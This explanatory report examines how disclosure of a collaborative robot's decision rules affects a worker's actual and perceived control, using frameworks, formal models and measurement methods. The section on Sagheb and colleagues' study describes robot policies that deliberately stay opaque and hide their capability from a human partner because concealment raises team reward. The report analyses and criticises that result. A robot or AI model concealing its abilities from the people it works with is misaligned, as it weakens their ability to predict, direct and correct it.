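# Transparency about robot decision rules and worker control in human-robot collaboration

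## Working beside a robot that makes some of its own decisions

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is built to share a workspace and a task with a person without a fence between them. It is typically a jointed arm at a workbench that fetches, holds, screws or passes parts while somebody works within its reach. If the arm repeats one programmed movement all day, that person soon knows all they need to know about it. A partly autonomous robot, by contrast, chooses some of its actions, such as which part to take or when to hand it over, while people set, approve or correct others. The person next to it works around decisions that they did not make and may not expect. How much control they keep over their own work depends on what they know about those decisions, when they learn it, and whether they can do anything about it.

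The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that the world's stock of industrial robots was 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. The research firm Omdia put cobot shipments in 2025 at nearly 150,000, according to the trade outlet Manufacturing Dive. The two counts come from different organisations, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable share.

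### What makes an application collaborative

The word "cobot" is common in factories and research, but the safety standards no longer use the term. The committee that drafted ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for industrial robot installations, deliberately left out "collaborative robot". The committee considers collaboration a property of the application, meaning the arm together with its gripper, the workpieces, the program and the surrounding equipment. The same arm can handle either of two payloads the committee mentions, a box of paper tissues or a hot metal bolt, but only the bolt could burn someone.

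Manufacturing Dive lists four ways of making an application safe enough to share:

- Power and force limiting caps how hard the arm can press or strike.
- Speed-and-separation monitoring slows or stops the arm as a person comes closer.
- A safety-rated monitored stop holds the arm still while somebody is in its space.
- Hand guiding lets a person lead the arm by hand.

These safeguards deal with force, speed and distance. Apart from hand guiding, they give the worker no say in which part the robot reaches for next. An installation can meet all the safety requirements while the robot decides who does what.

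### Programs, written rules and learned policies

In an assembly cell, a worker and a robot arm might share a bench and have two subtasks, A and B, left on a product. Either partner could do either subtask, and each subtask needs a different part from the bench. The robot does the subtask whose part is nearer its gripper, and the worker does the other. The parts' positions vary, so the robot does A in some cycles and B in others. The robot's decision rule is the condition that determines its choice, in this case which part is nearer.

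A robot with a fixed program has no rule for making decisions. An engineer programs it to fetch a part from one position, and it reaches for that position even if somebody has moved the part. A worker can learn the whole sequence by watching a few cycles.

The robot in the cell applies a rule that an engineer programmed to whatever its camera finds. Its actions vary, but anyone who knows the rule and can see the bench can usually predict the next one. A worker who does not know the rule sees the robot take A, A, B and then A again for no apparent reason.

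A learned policy is harder to explain to workers. Developers train a model on recorded demonstrations, or let it improve by trial and error, until it can choose a part from camera images. The trained model might also choose the nearer part in, say, nineteen cases out of twenty, but choose differently in poor light or when the worker's arm covers some of the bench. Nobody wrote this pattern down, so a supervisor has no exact rule to read out. The developers can offer a rough description of the robot's behaviour or a record of what it did in tests, but the description may be less accurate after retraining.

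It is hard to establish how many cobots already run on learned policies. The International Federation of Robotics reported in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* that robots using artificial intelligence to work independently are becoming more common. Jasmeet Singh of the technology firm Infosys told Manufacturing Dive that cobots can now recognise objects, adapt their movements and predict behaviour. Neither source gave a count, and both speak for businesses that gain from wider adoption.

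### What the worker can control

Worker control is the worker's actual power to settle the order, pace, method or allocation of their work, or to stop or redirect the robot. A worker can have some of these powers without the others. Order is the sequence in which tasks are done. A worker can lose control of pace without anyone giving an instruction, because a robot that presents a part every forty seconds sets how fast the worker must go. Method is how the worker does the job, and an arm that holds the workpiece at one fixed height determines the worker's posture. Task allocation is which tasks the person does and which the robot does. In the cell, the nearest-part rule determines this in every cycle, and the worker does the remaining tasks.

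A worker may also be able to stop the robot, correct it, override it or change its rule. ISO's committee treats emergency, protective and normal stops in separate clauses, so a stop of some kind is the power a worker is most likely to have. If the worker halts the arm on its way to part A and then restarts it, the arm heads for A again because A is still the nearer part. Correcting the robot means changing the action under way, for instance by leading the arm to B where the installation allows hand guiding. Overriding it means replacing the robot's choice with the worker's for this cycle, as a button marked "I'll take A" would do. Changing the rule, say to "the worker picks first", would alter every later cycle, and that is more often a job for an engineer or a manager than for the worker.

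Perceived autonomy is a worker's reported feeling of acting by their own choice, and it can be higher or lower than the control they actually have. A worker who happens to like the tasks the robot leaves them may feel free without deciding anything, while one with an override button may still feel driven by the machine. The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, warned in *Advanced Robotics and Automation* that a robot that adapts its behaviour without notifying the worker can add to a feeling of alienation and lost control. That warning concerns the feeling, which researchers measure mostly with questionnaires. Whether the worker also lost any actual control depends on whether they could have refused the adaptation.

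Engineers often reduce all this to a level of autonomy, a grade on a scale that runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018), a review of systems that combine human input with a robot's own control, traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank and describes a more recent debate about them. Kaber asked whether the levels are useful at all, Miller answered that they reduce a relation with many dimensions to a few, and Endsley defended their benefits. The assembly cell gives Miller's view some support, because the robot there decides which part it takes but may have no control over when a cycle begins, and a single grade would hide one of those facts. Still, the scales do capture a trade-off. At low autonomy the operator knows how the work is going but carries a heavy mental load, while high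 autonomy reduces that load but may also make the machine harder to observe and predict.

### What a worker can learn about the robot, and when

Disclosure is any information about the robot that reaches the worker, whether by motion, signal, screen, speech, training or document. Researchers more often use the word "transparency", which has several meanings. Alonso and de la Puente explain that exoskeleton designers call a robot transparent if it follows its wearer's movements without any resistance the wearer can feel. Even researchers who use the word to refer to information define it differently. Alonso and de la Puente's review quotes Iden, who defines transparency as the possibility of anticipating a system's imminent actions, and Miller, who holds that people must be able to know its mechanisms and rationale readily. A light that points to the next part would meet Iden's definition,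 but to meet Miller's the worker would need something closer to the robot's decision rule.

Six kinds of disclosure are worth keeping apart:

| Kind | In the assembly cell | What the worker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | The display shows that the arm is waiting for a part | Tell a waiting robot from a stuck one |
| Next action (intent disclosure) | A light marks part A before the arm moves | Keep clear, or start on B |
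| Reason for one action (reason disclosure) | A message: "part A was nearer" | Judge whether this choice made sense |
| General rule (rule disclosure) | A trainer explains that the robot always takes the nearer part | Foresee the choice in layouts not met before |
| Limits and uncertainty | A notice that the camera misjudges the distance to shiny parts | Know when to watch more closely |
| Failure | A signal that the grip on A failed, with the way to reset it | Take over, or put the error right |

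Alonso and de la Puente give a similar list: what the robot is doing and why, what it will do next, when and why it fails, and how to correct its errors. The list has no separate entry for the robot's general decision rule, which has to fit under "why".

That is a loss, because a reason and a rule can differ a good deal. If the robot reports "Part A was nearer," the worker cannot tell from that one message whether it always takes the nearer part or does so only when both parts weigh about the same, or whether it measures from the gripper or from the half-finished product. A worker who reads the message every cycle will probably guess the right rule in time, after some wrong guesses. Knowing the rule has limits too. When both parts are almost equally far away, even a worker who knows the rule perfectly cannot judge by eye which one the robot will take, so the light is more useful than the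 rule.

Telling workers a robot's decision rule can also give them a way to influence the robot that nobody designed. A worker who knows that the robot takes the nearer part, and who would rather do part A, can slide part B towards the gripper. A worker who sees only a light signalling the robot's next choice learns that it is about to take A, which helps only if they can still stop or override it.

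The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its content. Workers usually learn a robot's decision rules before the job, in training or from a handbook, and that information stays useful until the rules change. The robot has to signal its intent before the worker commits to a subtask. If a light comes on as the arm starts moving, the worker has only the duration of the reach to react. Information during the action, such as the path of the arm, helps people avoid collisions. Information afterwards comes too late to help in the current cycle, but it can correct the worker's expectations for the next one and help establish who or what caused an accident. Alonso and de la Puente describe Winfield and Jirotka's proposal that robots carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, to help investigate accidents.

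Different channels suit different kinds of information. The arm's motion can reveal its goal, and legibility measures how quickly and surely an observer can infer that goal from movement or display. Motion is poorly suited to conveying a reason, and it could hardly convey a general rule except through many repetitions. Lights and sounds are quick but convey little. Speech and screens can convey reasons, but they take attention that the worker may need for manual work. Training and documents can explain the rule and its exceptions, but they cannot show what the robot is about to do.

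EU-OSHA cautions that disclosing too much can bury the information that matters. Transparency also creates work. In a workshop proposal, *Transparent Autonomy and Human Work Interaction Design*, Bouzekri, Clemmensen and colleagues (2025) note that workers take on new tasks when they exchange intentions and explanations with a machine. On a line with a fixed cycle time, those tasks reduce the time available for assembly.

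### Two frameworks

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out what the operator of an autonomous system should be able to see. Its situation-awareness-based transparency model has three levels, adapted from Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen. Level 1 covers the system's state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasons for those actions, including the constraints on them. Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty. People often shorten level 3 to "what comes next", which is slightly misleading because the next action belongs to level 1. In the assembly cell, "about to take part A" belongs to level 1, "A is nearer" to level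 2, and "the grip will probably hold" to level 3.

Chen and colleagues describe a display much like one that a robot work cell might use. It helps an operator choose which of several unmanned vehicles to send to a target. On the map, a larger icon means an earlier arrival, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. If the system suggests a different vehicle because the closest one lacks the right equipment, the operator can see why at a glance.

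In Chen and colleagues' model, an operator does not always need all three levels of transparency. One who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues hope that trust will match the system's real reliability, so that people accept its good suggestions and reject its bad ones. A display that reveals an unreliable system ought therefore to lower trust. The model is limited on the factory floor because it assumes an operator who supervises a machine and decides whether to intervene. A worker at a bench may see all three levels on a screen but have no authority to intervene. Information in the model also flows mostly from machine to person, and *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2018) proposed extending the model to transparency in both directions.

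In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) derived three requirements from teamwork. Observability means each party shows the other the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the task and surroundings. Predictability means each party acts regularly enough for the other to rely on its actions when planning. Directability means each party can direct the other's behaviour and accept direction in return.

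Directability is the requirement that matters most for worker control. It is the power to assign a task, refuse one, or change what the robot does, whereas observability and predictability concern what the worker can know. The distinction is slightly blurred, since Johnson and colleagues also count a warning that alters somebody's behaviour as a form of direction. Some other researchers, cited by Chen and colleagues, list directability among the features of transparency itself. Combining the two could let an employer install an informative screen that gives the worker no way to direct the robot, and still call the robot transparent and the worker in control.

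Johnson and colleagues use the example of a guide dog to explain why the need for direction arises. The dog makes up for a blind person's lack of sight, but the person then needs some control over where the dog leads them. Similarly, a robot at the bench relieves the worker of half the assembly, but the worker, who used to decide the order of A and B alone, now needs a way to settle it with the robot. Johnson and colleagues also cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which a science team worked through a distant robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, were puzzled by some of its decisions, and had no authority over certain actions that only the robot could perform.

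They say designers should provide enough of each requirement to support the joint work, and they warn against maximising any of them. How much of one is enough depends on the other two. For example, an override button and an early light showing the robot's choice are of little use without each other, because the worker has to learn of the choice before the gripper closes and be able to change it.

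Directability also means that the robot can direct the person. Johnson and colleagues intend this, and in a good team it is harmless or even useful, as when a colleague calls out a warning. But when the robot in the cell picks up part A, it in effect assigns part B to the worker, without giving a command that anyone could question or refuse.

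## Formal models of when disclosure helps a worker choose

A formal model derives conclusions from stated assumptions. For a worker who shares a bench with a robot, it can show when a piece of information would change the worker's best choice and how much that change is worth, but not whether a worker with gloves on and a quota to meet will notice the information or have time to use it.

### The assembly cell in numbers

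Suppose the worker and the robot in the assembly cell choose their subtasks at the same moment, and the robot takes subtask A in half the cycles. If both choose the same subtask, the clash delays the work by 20 seconds, after which the robot keeps its part and the worker does the other subtask. Waiting for the robot causes the same delay. These figures are illustrative and were not measured in a factory.

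A worker who knows nothing about the robot's next move will clash with it half the time, whichever subtask they choose. At 20 seconds lost per clash, the expected loss is 0.5 × 20 = 10 seconds per cycle. If a light shows the robot's choice before the worker chooses, the worker takes the other subtask and the loss falls to 0. If the light comes on when the worker is already reaching, the expected loss is 10 seconds again. It is also 10 seconds if the light comes on early but a screen dictates the worker's subtask, because the worker can see the clash coming but is not allowed to swap.

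Decision theorists define the value of information as the result of choosing well after a message minus the result of choosing well without it. The early light is worth 10 seconds a cycle, but the late light is worth nothing, however clear, because it cannot change the choice.

A worker who knows the nearest-part rule does not need the light unless the parts lie almost equally far away. If the worker misjudges the distances in one cycle out of ten, the average loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 seconds a cycle. If the robot uses a trained model that follows the rule in only nineteen cases out of twenty, the average loss is 1 second a cycle even when the worker judges every distance correctly. On time alone, the light therefore does slightly better than the rule.

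Knowing the rule becomes more useful if the worker may place the parts. Suppose the worker prefers A, perhaps because B strains the shoulder. With the light alone, the worker does whichever part the robot leaves, which is A in half the cycles. A worker who knows the rule can slide B towards the gripper and get A every time.

| What the worker has | Expected loss per cycle | Cycles in which the worker gets the preferred subtask |
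|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 10 seconds | Half |
| Intent, shown before the worker chooses | 0 | Half |
| Intent, shown too late | 10 seconds | Half |
| Intent, shown early, but a screen fixes the worker's order | 10 seconds | Half |
| The rule, with the parts already in place | 0 to 2 seconds | Half |
| The rule, with the worker placing the parts | 0 | All |

The worker decides who does what only in the last row. An "I'll take A" button would give the same result more openly, provided the robot obeyed it before starting to move. Placing the parts would help even the worker whose screen dictates A, because the robot would always take B and the clashes would stop, although the order would still come from the screen.

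Worker and employer may value the last column differently. An employer who counts only seconds has a reason to install the light but little reason to explain the rule, and one who regards sliding parts as tampering has a reason to keep the rule secret. If a slide takes 3 seconds and happens in half the cycles, it adds an average of 1.5 seconds per cycle, which a worker with a sore shoulder may think worthwhile and a production manager may not.

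### Reading the goal from the arm's path

Many robots have no light to announce the next part, and the worker has to read the choice from the arm's movement. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled an observer who reasons backwards from the path to the goal. The observer knows the possible goals and expects the arm to move efficiently towards whichever one it has, an expectation that psychologists call the principle of rational action. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

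P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the probability the observer gave each goal before the arm moved, one half for each part in the cell. The middle term is high if the path so far is an efficient start toward that goal. It shrinks exponentially with the path's extra cost, which is the cost of the movement so far, plus the minimum cost of reaching the goal from the current position, minus the minimum cost of the whole trip.

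A small example, with path length as the cost, shows the effect. Part A lies 40 centimetres ahead of the gripper and 10 to the left, and part B lies 40 ahead and 10 to the right. Suppose the observer considers a path about 2.7 times less likely for every 5 centimetres of waste. When the gripper is halfway along a straight line to A, it has wasted nothing if its goal is A and 4.4 centimetres if its goal is B, so the observer gives A a probability of about 0.71. If the arm instead swings out to a point 20 centimetres ahead and 15 to the left before turning towards A, the waste at that point is 4.4 centimetres for A and 15.8 for B, and the probability of A rises to 0.91.

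The swing lengthens the gripper's path from 41.2 to 45.6 centimetres. A worker who wants to be 90 per cent sure before starting on B can start when the gripper has travelled about 25 centimetres, instead of about 32 on the straight path. At 25 centimetres a second, the worker can start three tenths of a second sooner, which is useful but a small gain compared with that from a light that comes on before the arm leaves its rest position.

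Dragan and colleagues measure legibility as the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal over the whole movement, with early moments weighted more heavily. The robot looks for the path with the highest score, which is why it exaggerates its movement. A path is predictable if somebody who already knows the goal would expect it, which here means the straight line. Their experiments supported the model's implication that legibility and predictability can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how much the path could surprise people, because they found that beyond this limit novices grew confused and less sure of the goal.

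Several of the model's assumptions are hard to meet on a factory floor. The worker has to know which goals are possible and watch the arm, though they may be looking at a screw. They also have to expect the arm to move efficiently. A learned policy that takes detours for no reason will mislead an observer who assumes every detour has a purpose. Even a legible path reveals only the goal of the current reach.

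### A game in which hiding can pay

Exaggerated movement takes time and effort that the robot could have used for the task. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) examines whether it is always worthwhile, even when the robot and its human partner have exactly the same goal. The paper models the pair as players in a game with a shared reward. The human knows the task but not the robot's "type", a hidden fact that stays fixed throughout. In the paper's examples, the type is the robot's ability. A "capable" robot can reach every block, while a "confused" one can reach only the nearer blocks. Knowing the type is closest to knowing the robot's limits. It helps the human predict the robot's next action or decision rule, but it is not the same as knowing either.

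The human starts with a belief about the type and revises it after every step:

new belief in a type ∝ old belief in that type × P(the robot's action | situation, type)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the type where the goal stood before. If both types would have acted the same way, the belief does not move. The worth of a position then depends on the situation s and the belief b together:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(type) × V(next s, next b)

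Here r(s) is the immediate reward, and the sum is over the value of the next position for each type of robot, weighted by how likely the human thinks that type is. The maximum is taken over one action for the human, who has to choose without knowing the robot's type, and one action for each type of robot, which knows its own type. Revealing the type brings no reward in itself, so a movement that reveals it is worthwhile only if the human's better-informed later choices gain more reward than the movement loses.

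In this game, a robot counts as transparent if the human ends up with different beliefs about different types, and opaque if the human's belief is the same whichever type the robot is.

In the worked example, the human and robot share a single position on a line from 0 to 2. The team earns 1 if it ends at the near block, at 0, and 2 if it ends at the far block, at 2. It earns nothing if it ends anywhere else. At each of five steps, the human moves the pair by 0.2 in either direction or holds still. A capable robot adds 0.1 in either direction, while a confused robot can add 0.1 only to the left. The pair starts at 0.6, and the human believes there is a 0.2 chance that the robot is capable.

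If the human knew the robot was capable, both would move right, covering 0.3 a step, and reach the far block. If the human knew it was confused, they would settle for the near one. But when Sagheb and colleagues solved the equations for a human who does not know the robot's type, both types moved left from the first step. The team took the near block, and the capable robot never revealed that it could have reached the far one. This was true even when a simulated human moved at random, and they call such a robot fully opaque. From a starting point of 1.0, a human who played well still learned nothing, but if the human happened to push right, the capable robot did too. That robot is only "rationally opaque", because its actions reveal its type only when the human does not play well.

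### How much depends on slow learning

The first result looks odd, because the human could test the robot by pushing right once. From 0.6, a capable robot that joins in brings the pair to 0.9, and four more steps of 0.3 take them to the far block. A confused robot pulls left and leaves them at 0.7, from which they can get back to the near block with a step to spare. A worker who identifies the robot's type after that one step can therefore expect 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, against 1 for going left at once, so hiding is not the best policy for that worker at this starting point.

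The human in the example must learn more slowly than that. In the run that started at 1.0, the belief that the robot was capable ended at only 0.4, although a confused robot could never have moved right. Many of the simulated humans in the paper change their belief by a fixed amount per step. If that amount is 0.1, a human who has just felt the robot push right from 0.6 still thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is confused. They therefore see a 70 per cent risk that continuing would leave them between the blocks with nothing, so they turn back and gain nothing from the test. By the same calculation, testing becomes worthwhile once a single revealing step shifts the belief by more than about 0.35.

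Slow learning only partly explains why opaque behaviour can be optimal. Sagheb and colleagues also simulated an ideal learner, who knows how each type of robot behaves and identifies the type as soon as the two act differently. In short interactions, opaque behaviour was still optimal from some starting points. In a constructed example, the pair starts at 0.9 with four steps left. Pushing right beside a confused robot brings them to 1.0 with three steps left, which cover only 0.9, so they stop 0.1 short of the near block. Testing the robot by pushing right yields 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4, against 1 for going left, so even an ideal learner should go left.

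The same pattern held in simulations on the line and with a virtual arm reaching for three goals. Hiding was optimal from a larger share of starting points when interactions were shorter and when the human learned more slowly or forgot what the robot had done.

Most people who work beside a robot do so for months, and by the model's logic that favours openness. A regular worker would know the robot's ability after a few shifts, but might have to learn it again whenever somebody retrained the robot or changed its gripper. A temporary worker on a first morning is closer to the short game.

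A label could also tell the worker the robot's type without using a step of the task. In both of the starting positions above, a worker who learned the type before the first step would expect 1.2, so a plate on the robot reading "reaches the far block" would be worth 0.2 of a near block. Hiding the type does better in the game because the robot can inform its partner only by moving, and a step spent on informing may be lost to the task. Sagheb and colleagues restrict their claim to robot actions, and their result gives no reason to leave a robot's abilities out of the training or off the screen. Reading a screen also takes time, which a fuller model would have to count.

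### Two studies with people

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the idea with human partners, comparing a robot that followed the optimal, opaque policy with one that received an extra reward for revealing its type.

The online study used shared autonomy. Participants drove a simulated car to pass another vehicle, turn or park. Each task had three steps, and at each step the car moved by the sum of the person's and the robot's inputs. Of 44 people recruited, 30 passed the comprehension questions and finished. Teams scored higher with the opaque robot across all tasks. The gain was statistically significant for passing and turning individually, but the paper does not report a significant gain for parking. Participants had no clear preference for either robot.

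In the second study, 13 people from the Virginia Tech community each built eight six-block towers with a real robot arm. After each tower, the researchers asked which type of robot the participant had worked with. Participants answered correctly 48 per cent of the time with the opaque robot, about the rate expected from guessing, and 75 per cent of the time with the transparent robot. As in the first study, scores were higher with the opaque robot, and participants did not clearly prefer either.

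That result depends heavily on the scoring. A team gained 0.5 points when person and robot picked the same block and lost 0.5 when they differed, while a taller block added just 0.1. Guessing the robot's next block was therefore worth ten times as much as building higher. The opaque robot picked the same block whatever its type, and Sagheb and colleagues suggest that this consistency helped people coordinate with it. Its partners knew less about its type but may have been better at predicting its next move. The study is therefore weak evidence against disclosure in general, since the robot's predictability seems to have helped teams while knowing its type did not.

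The arm also waited to move until the participant had placed a block, so that nobody could copy its choice. In terms of the assembly cell example, participants learned the robot's intent too late to use it. If a light had shown the robot's next block beforehand, people could have matched either robot every time, and the gap in scores would probably have shrunk or vanished.

The tests also treat the 180 pairs of trials, from 30 people online, as independent. Trials from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. The evidence is weaker still because participants played short games for a small reward rather than working a shift.

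### What the score leaves out

The more basic objection to the game is that V measures only the team's reward, so the human's choices matter only through the reward they produce. A worker who picks the near block knowing all the options scores 1, and so does a worker whose partner has made the far block unattainable without saying so. If worker control matters for its own sake, V does not capture it.

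A designer could add a separate value for the worker's knowledge to the model. From 0.9 with four steps left, testing the robot earns 0.6 less than going left, so the robot should reveal itself whenever that value exceeds 0.6. It may matter a good deal whether the engineer, the employer or the worker chooses the value. Some would also object to trading control against blocks at all, because control concerns who gets to make such trades.

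The assumption of a shared reward is just as important. At a real bench the robot's objective usually comes from the employer and may be throughput, while the worker also cares about posture, fatigue and variety. The worker who slides part B towards the gripper has an aim that is not part of the robot's objective. Hiding information at work can therefore be a way of getting one partner to serve the other's ends, which is impossible in a game where both partners have the same reward.

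### Control as a relation between reasons and actions

Another tradition defines control without a score. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted humans to remain responsible for decisions to use force but could not say exactly what that required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered a philosophical account meant to apply to other machines too, including self-driving cars.

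They first argue that being "in the loop" is not enough to give a person control. Somebody who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but lacks the information or the options to influence what happens. The same would hold for an assembly worker who confirms the robot's every choice with a foot pedal because the line stops otherwise. They add that even a person with causal influence may lack control if they cannot respond properly in the time available or cannot understand what the system can do.

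Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's positive account draws on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The account extends this process to include machines and gives two necessary conditions.

The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do in different circumstances. They illustrate it with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but relied on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A learned policy that picks the correct part because of how the afternoon light falls on it has the same defect.

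The nearest-part robot would act the same way if the worker had a strained shoulder and part B were heavy, so it does not track that reason. A robot that let the worker reserve a subtask would come closer to doing so.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires the relevant reasons to be human but does not specify whose they are. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control without tracking its operator's reasons in every circumstance, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others along the chain. They also accept that a system under such control can serve bad ends. A robot cell that carries out the production manager's plan might therefore meet the definition even if the worker at the bench controls nothing. To get from meaningful human control to worker control, one has to add the moral or political premise that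 the worker's own reasons are among the relevant ones, which the theory does not supply.

The second condition, tracing, is that responsibility for what the system does leads back to at least one person involved in its design or use who is in a position to understand its abilities and effects. For example, a drunk driver could not steer properly when they crashed but is responsible for having chosen to drink. With machines, several people are involved. A pilot should check before take-off whether the cockpit systems will allow them to do what they ought to do, but has to rely on engineers and inspectors for that check. If the engineers or inspectors failed in their part, the responsibility may move to them.

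If the cell's engineers knew that the camera misjudges shiny parts and nobody told the worker, the worker should not bear sole responsibility for a crushed finger. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that users have a duty to check a system before working with it, and designers a duty to make this possible. A worker can hardly check a decision rule that nobody will explain. Yet the tracing condition requires only that some human in the chain understand the system, and that person could be an engineer in another city. If the robot uses a learned policy, it may be hard to find anyone who understands it.

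Later authors put more emphasis on the person's understanding. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as the unity of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, and note that the concept has no universally accepted meaning. They insist that human choices must actually shape the outcome. For example, if a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the system must let the physician change it and must carry out the revised result. But they would also match the human's authority to the risk, giving the machine full autonomy in routine, low-risk matters and leaving dangerous decisions to a human. This scheme suits surgery better than a workbench, where choosing which of two parts the robot picks up carries very little risk. The machine could therefore allocate tasks without giving the worker any say.

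*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) treats control as a matter of degree that depends on the setting and on people's competence. It considers control meaningful only if people have enough mental capacity to exercise it and the system is predictable enough. By that standard, a worker with an override button but only four seconds to spare per cycle may have less control than the button appears to provide.

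### From conditions to interfaces

Neither condition tells an engineer what to put on a display. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) tries to close that gap for extended reality, the family of headsets and displays that overlay digital images on a person's surroundings or replace them. It compares the coordination problems that recur in three scenarios of people working with robots, and derives six matters that an interface must make visible and open to action if people are to judge, authorise and revise what a robot does. The paper names the dimensions, and the bench examples below apply them to the assembly cell:

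- **Joint action possibilities:** what the person and the robot can each do. The display might show that both can reach A but only the robot can lift B.
- **Sociophysical constraints:** the difference between what is technically feasible and what is appropriate. The arm could pass a part across the worker's face, and should not.
- **Uncertainty and plan validity:** whether the plan still holds when information changes or is missing, for instance because somebody's sleeve now hides part A from the camera.
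- **Multimodal control:** how the robot turns human input into behaviour. The worker points at A or says "mine", and the robot leaves it.
- **Roles and handover:** who is in charge when there are several people, such as a worker and a line supervisor who want different things.
- **Anticipatory recovery:** signs that the robot's action and the person's expectation are drifting apart, early enough to do something about it.

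Half of this list would fit into the levels of transparency that Chen and colleagues proposed for operators' displays. The rest, especially multimodal control, falls under what Johnson and colleagues call directability. The list has no separate entry for the robot's general rule or for the power to change it. A worker with such a headset might settle every choice with the robot and still have no influence on how it chooses the next time.

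The six dimensions come from reasoning about scenarios. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* leaves open how an interface can support intervention without overloading people, and how to find out whether it increases their influence over the robot. Researchers on automated driving face the second question too. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) addresses the conditions of tracking and tracing, and compares drivers' reports of being in meaningful control with measurements of how they and the car behaved.

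## How researchers measure a worker's control

Researchers can ask workers how much control they have, or they can record what workers do. Questionnaires measure perceived autonomy rather than actual control. Psychologists also study the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an action and its effects, sometimes by asking people to judge time intervals of a fraction of a second. Records of behaviour come closest to measuring worker control, but a single count, such as how often somebody overrides the robot, is easy to misread.

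### Questionnaires on autonomy

Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of belonging). *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a study of decisions made with AI support, describes the need for autonomy as the need to have choices and initiate one's own actions. To measure autonomy, researchers ask people to rate statements, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An example for the assembly cell would be "I felt free to do the assembly in my own way."

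*Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots* (2019) rejected an existing autonomy inventory because it measures a lasting trait, whereas a robot's help has a momentary effect. An independent-minded worker would score much the same on a trait measure before and after a robot took over choosing parts. The paper describes a new 94-item survey, still being validated, that covers topics such as authorship and susceptibility to control.

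Job decision latitude comes from research on stress at work. Karasek defined it in 1979 as "the discretion permitted to the worker in deciding how to meet" the demands of the job. The concept describes what the job allows, so it is closer to worker control than a psychological need is. However, a questionnaire item such as "I can decide for myself how to keep up with the line" measures what the worker believes the job allows. A worker who has never heard of the override button will disagree with the item, and so may one who knows that the supervisor dislikes its use.

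Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025), in *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, varied how much control participants had over a cobot that helped them assemble keyboards. One group could only pause the cobot, a second could also change its speed and reallocate tasks, and a third could edit its program as well. All participants then completed a questionnaire with separate scales for autonomy over scheduling, method and decisions. In the second group, most scores for scheduling and method fell compared with manual work, while most scores for decisions rose, a difference that a single autonomy score would have hidden.

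Process control is a person's say in how a decision is reached, as distinct from their say in the decision itself. Thibaut and Walker drew this distinction in the 1970s in their research on fair procedures in legal disputes. A questionnaire item measuring process control might read, "I could tell the system which subtask I wanted before it assigned the work." A worker could truthfully agree with this item without ever getting the subtask they asked for.

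### Rating the sense of agency

The most direct way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people whether they caused something. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people press a key to make a computer move a game character, then rate how far they had "caused the character to move in the last round", from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement").

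Other researchers average several questions into one score. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used six questions about household robots, modelled on an established scale. They covered control, intention, predictability of outcomes, free will, decision making and responsibility. The questions had good internal consistency, but the average mixes how well people felt they could predict outcomes with how much control they felt they had.

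Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker rates a robot 2 on control, intention, free will and decision making, 3 on responsibility and 1 on predictability, for an average of 2.0. The employer then installs a light that shows the robot's next part, and the worker's predictability rating rises to 4. This raises the average "sense of agency" score to 2.5, although the worker has gained no new way to control the robot. The six answers are therefore more useful separately for studying disclosure.

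Another weakness of ratings, which *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out, is that people may guess what the experimenter hopes to hear and answer accordingly. This is one reason psychologists looked for a measure that does not involve asking about agency.

### Intentional binding

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, found a possible measure of control in people's sense of time. Nine people watched a clock hand that circled every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been when they pressed it. In other blocks, the key press set off a tone a quarter of a second later, and they reported the time of either the press or the tone. Because people misjudge the time of single events, the researchers used their judgements of a press alone and a tone alone as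 a baseline.

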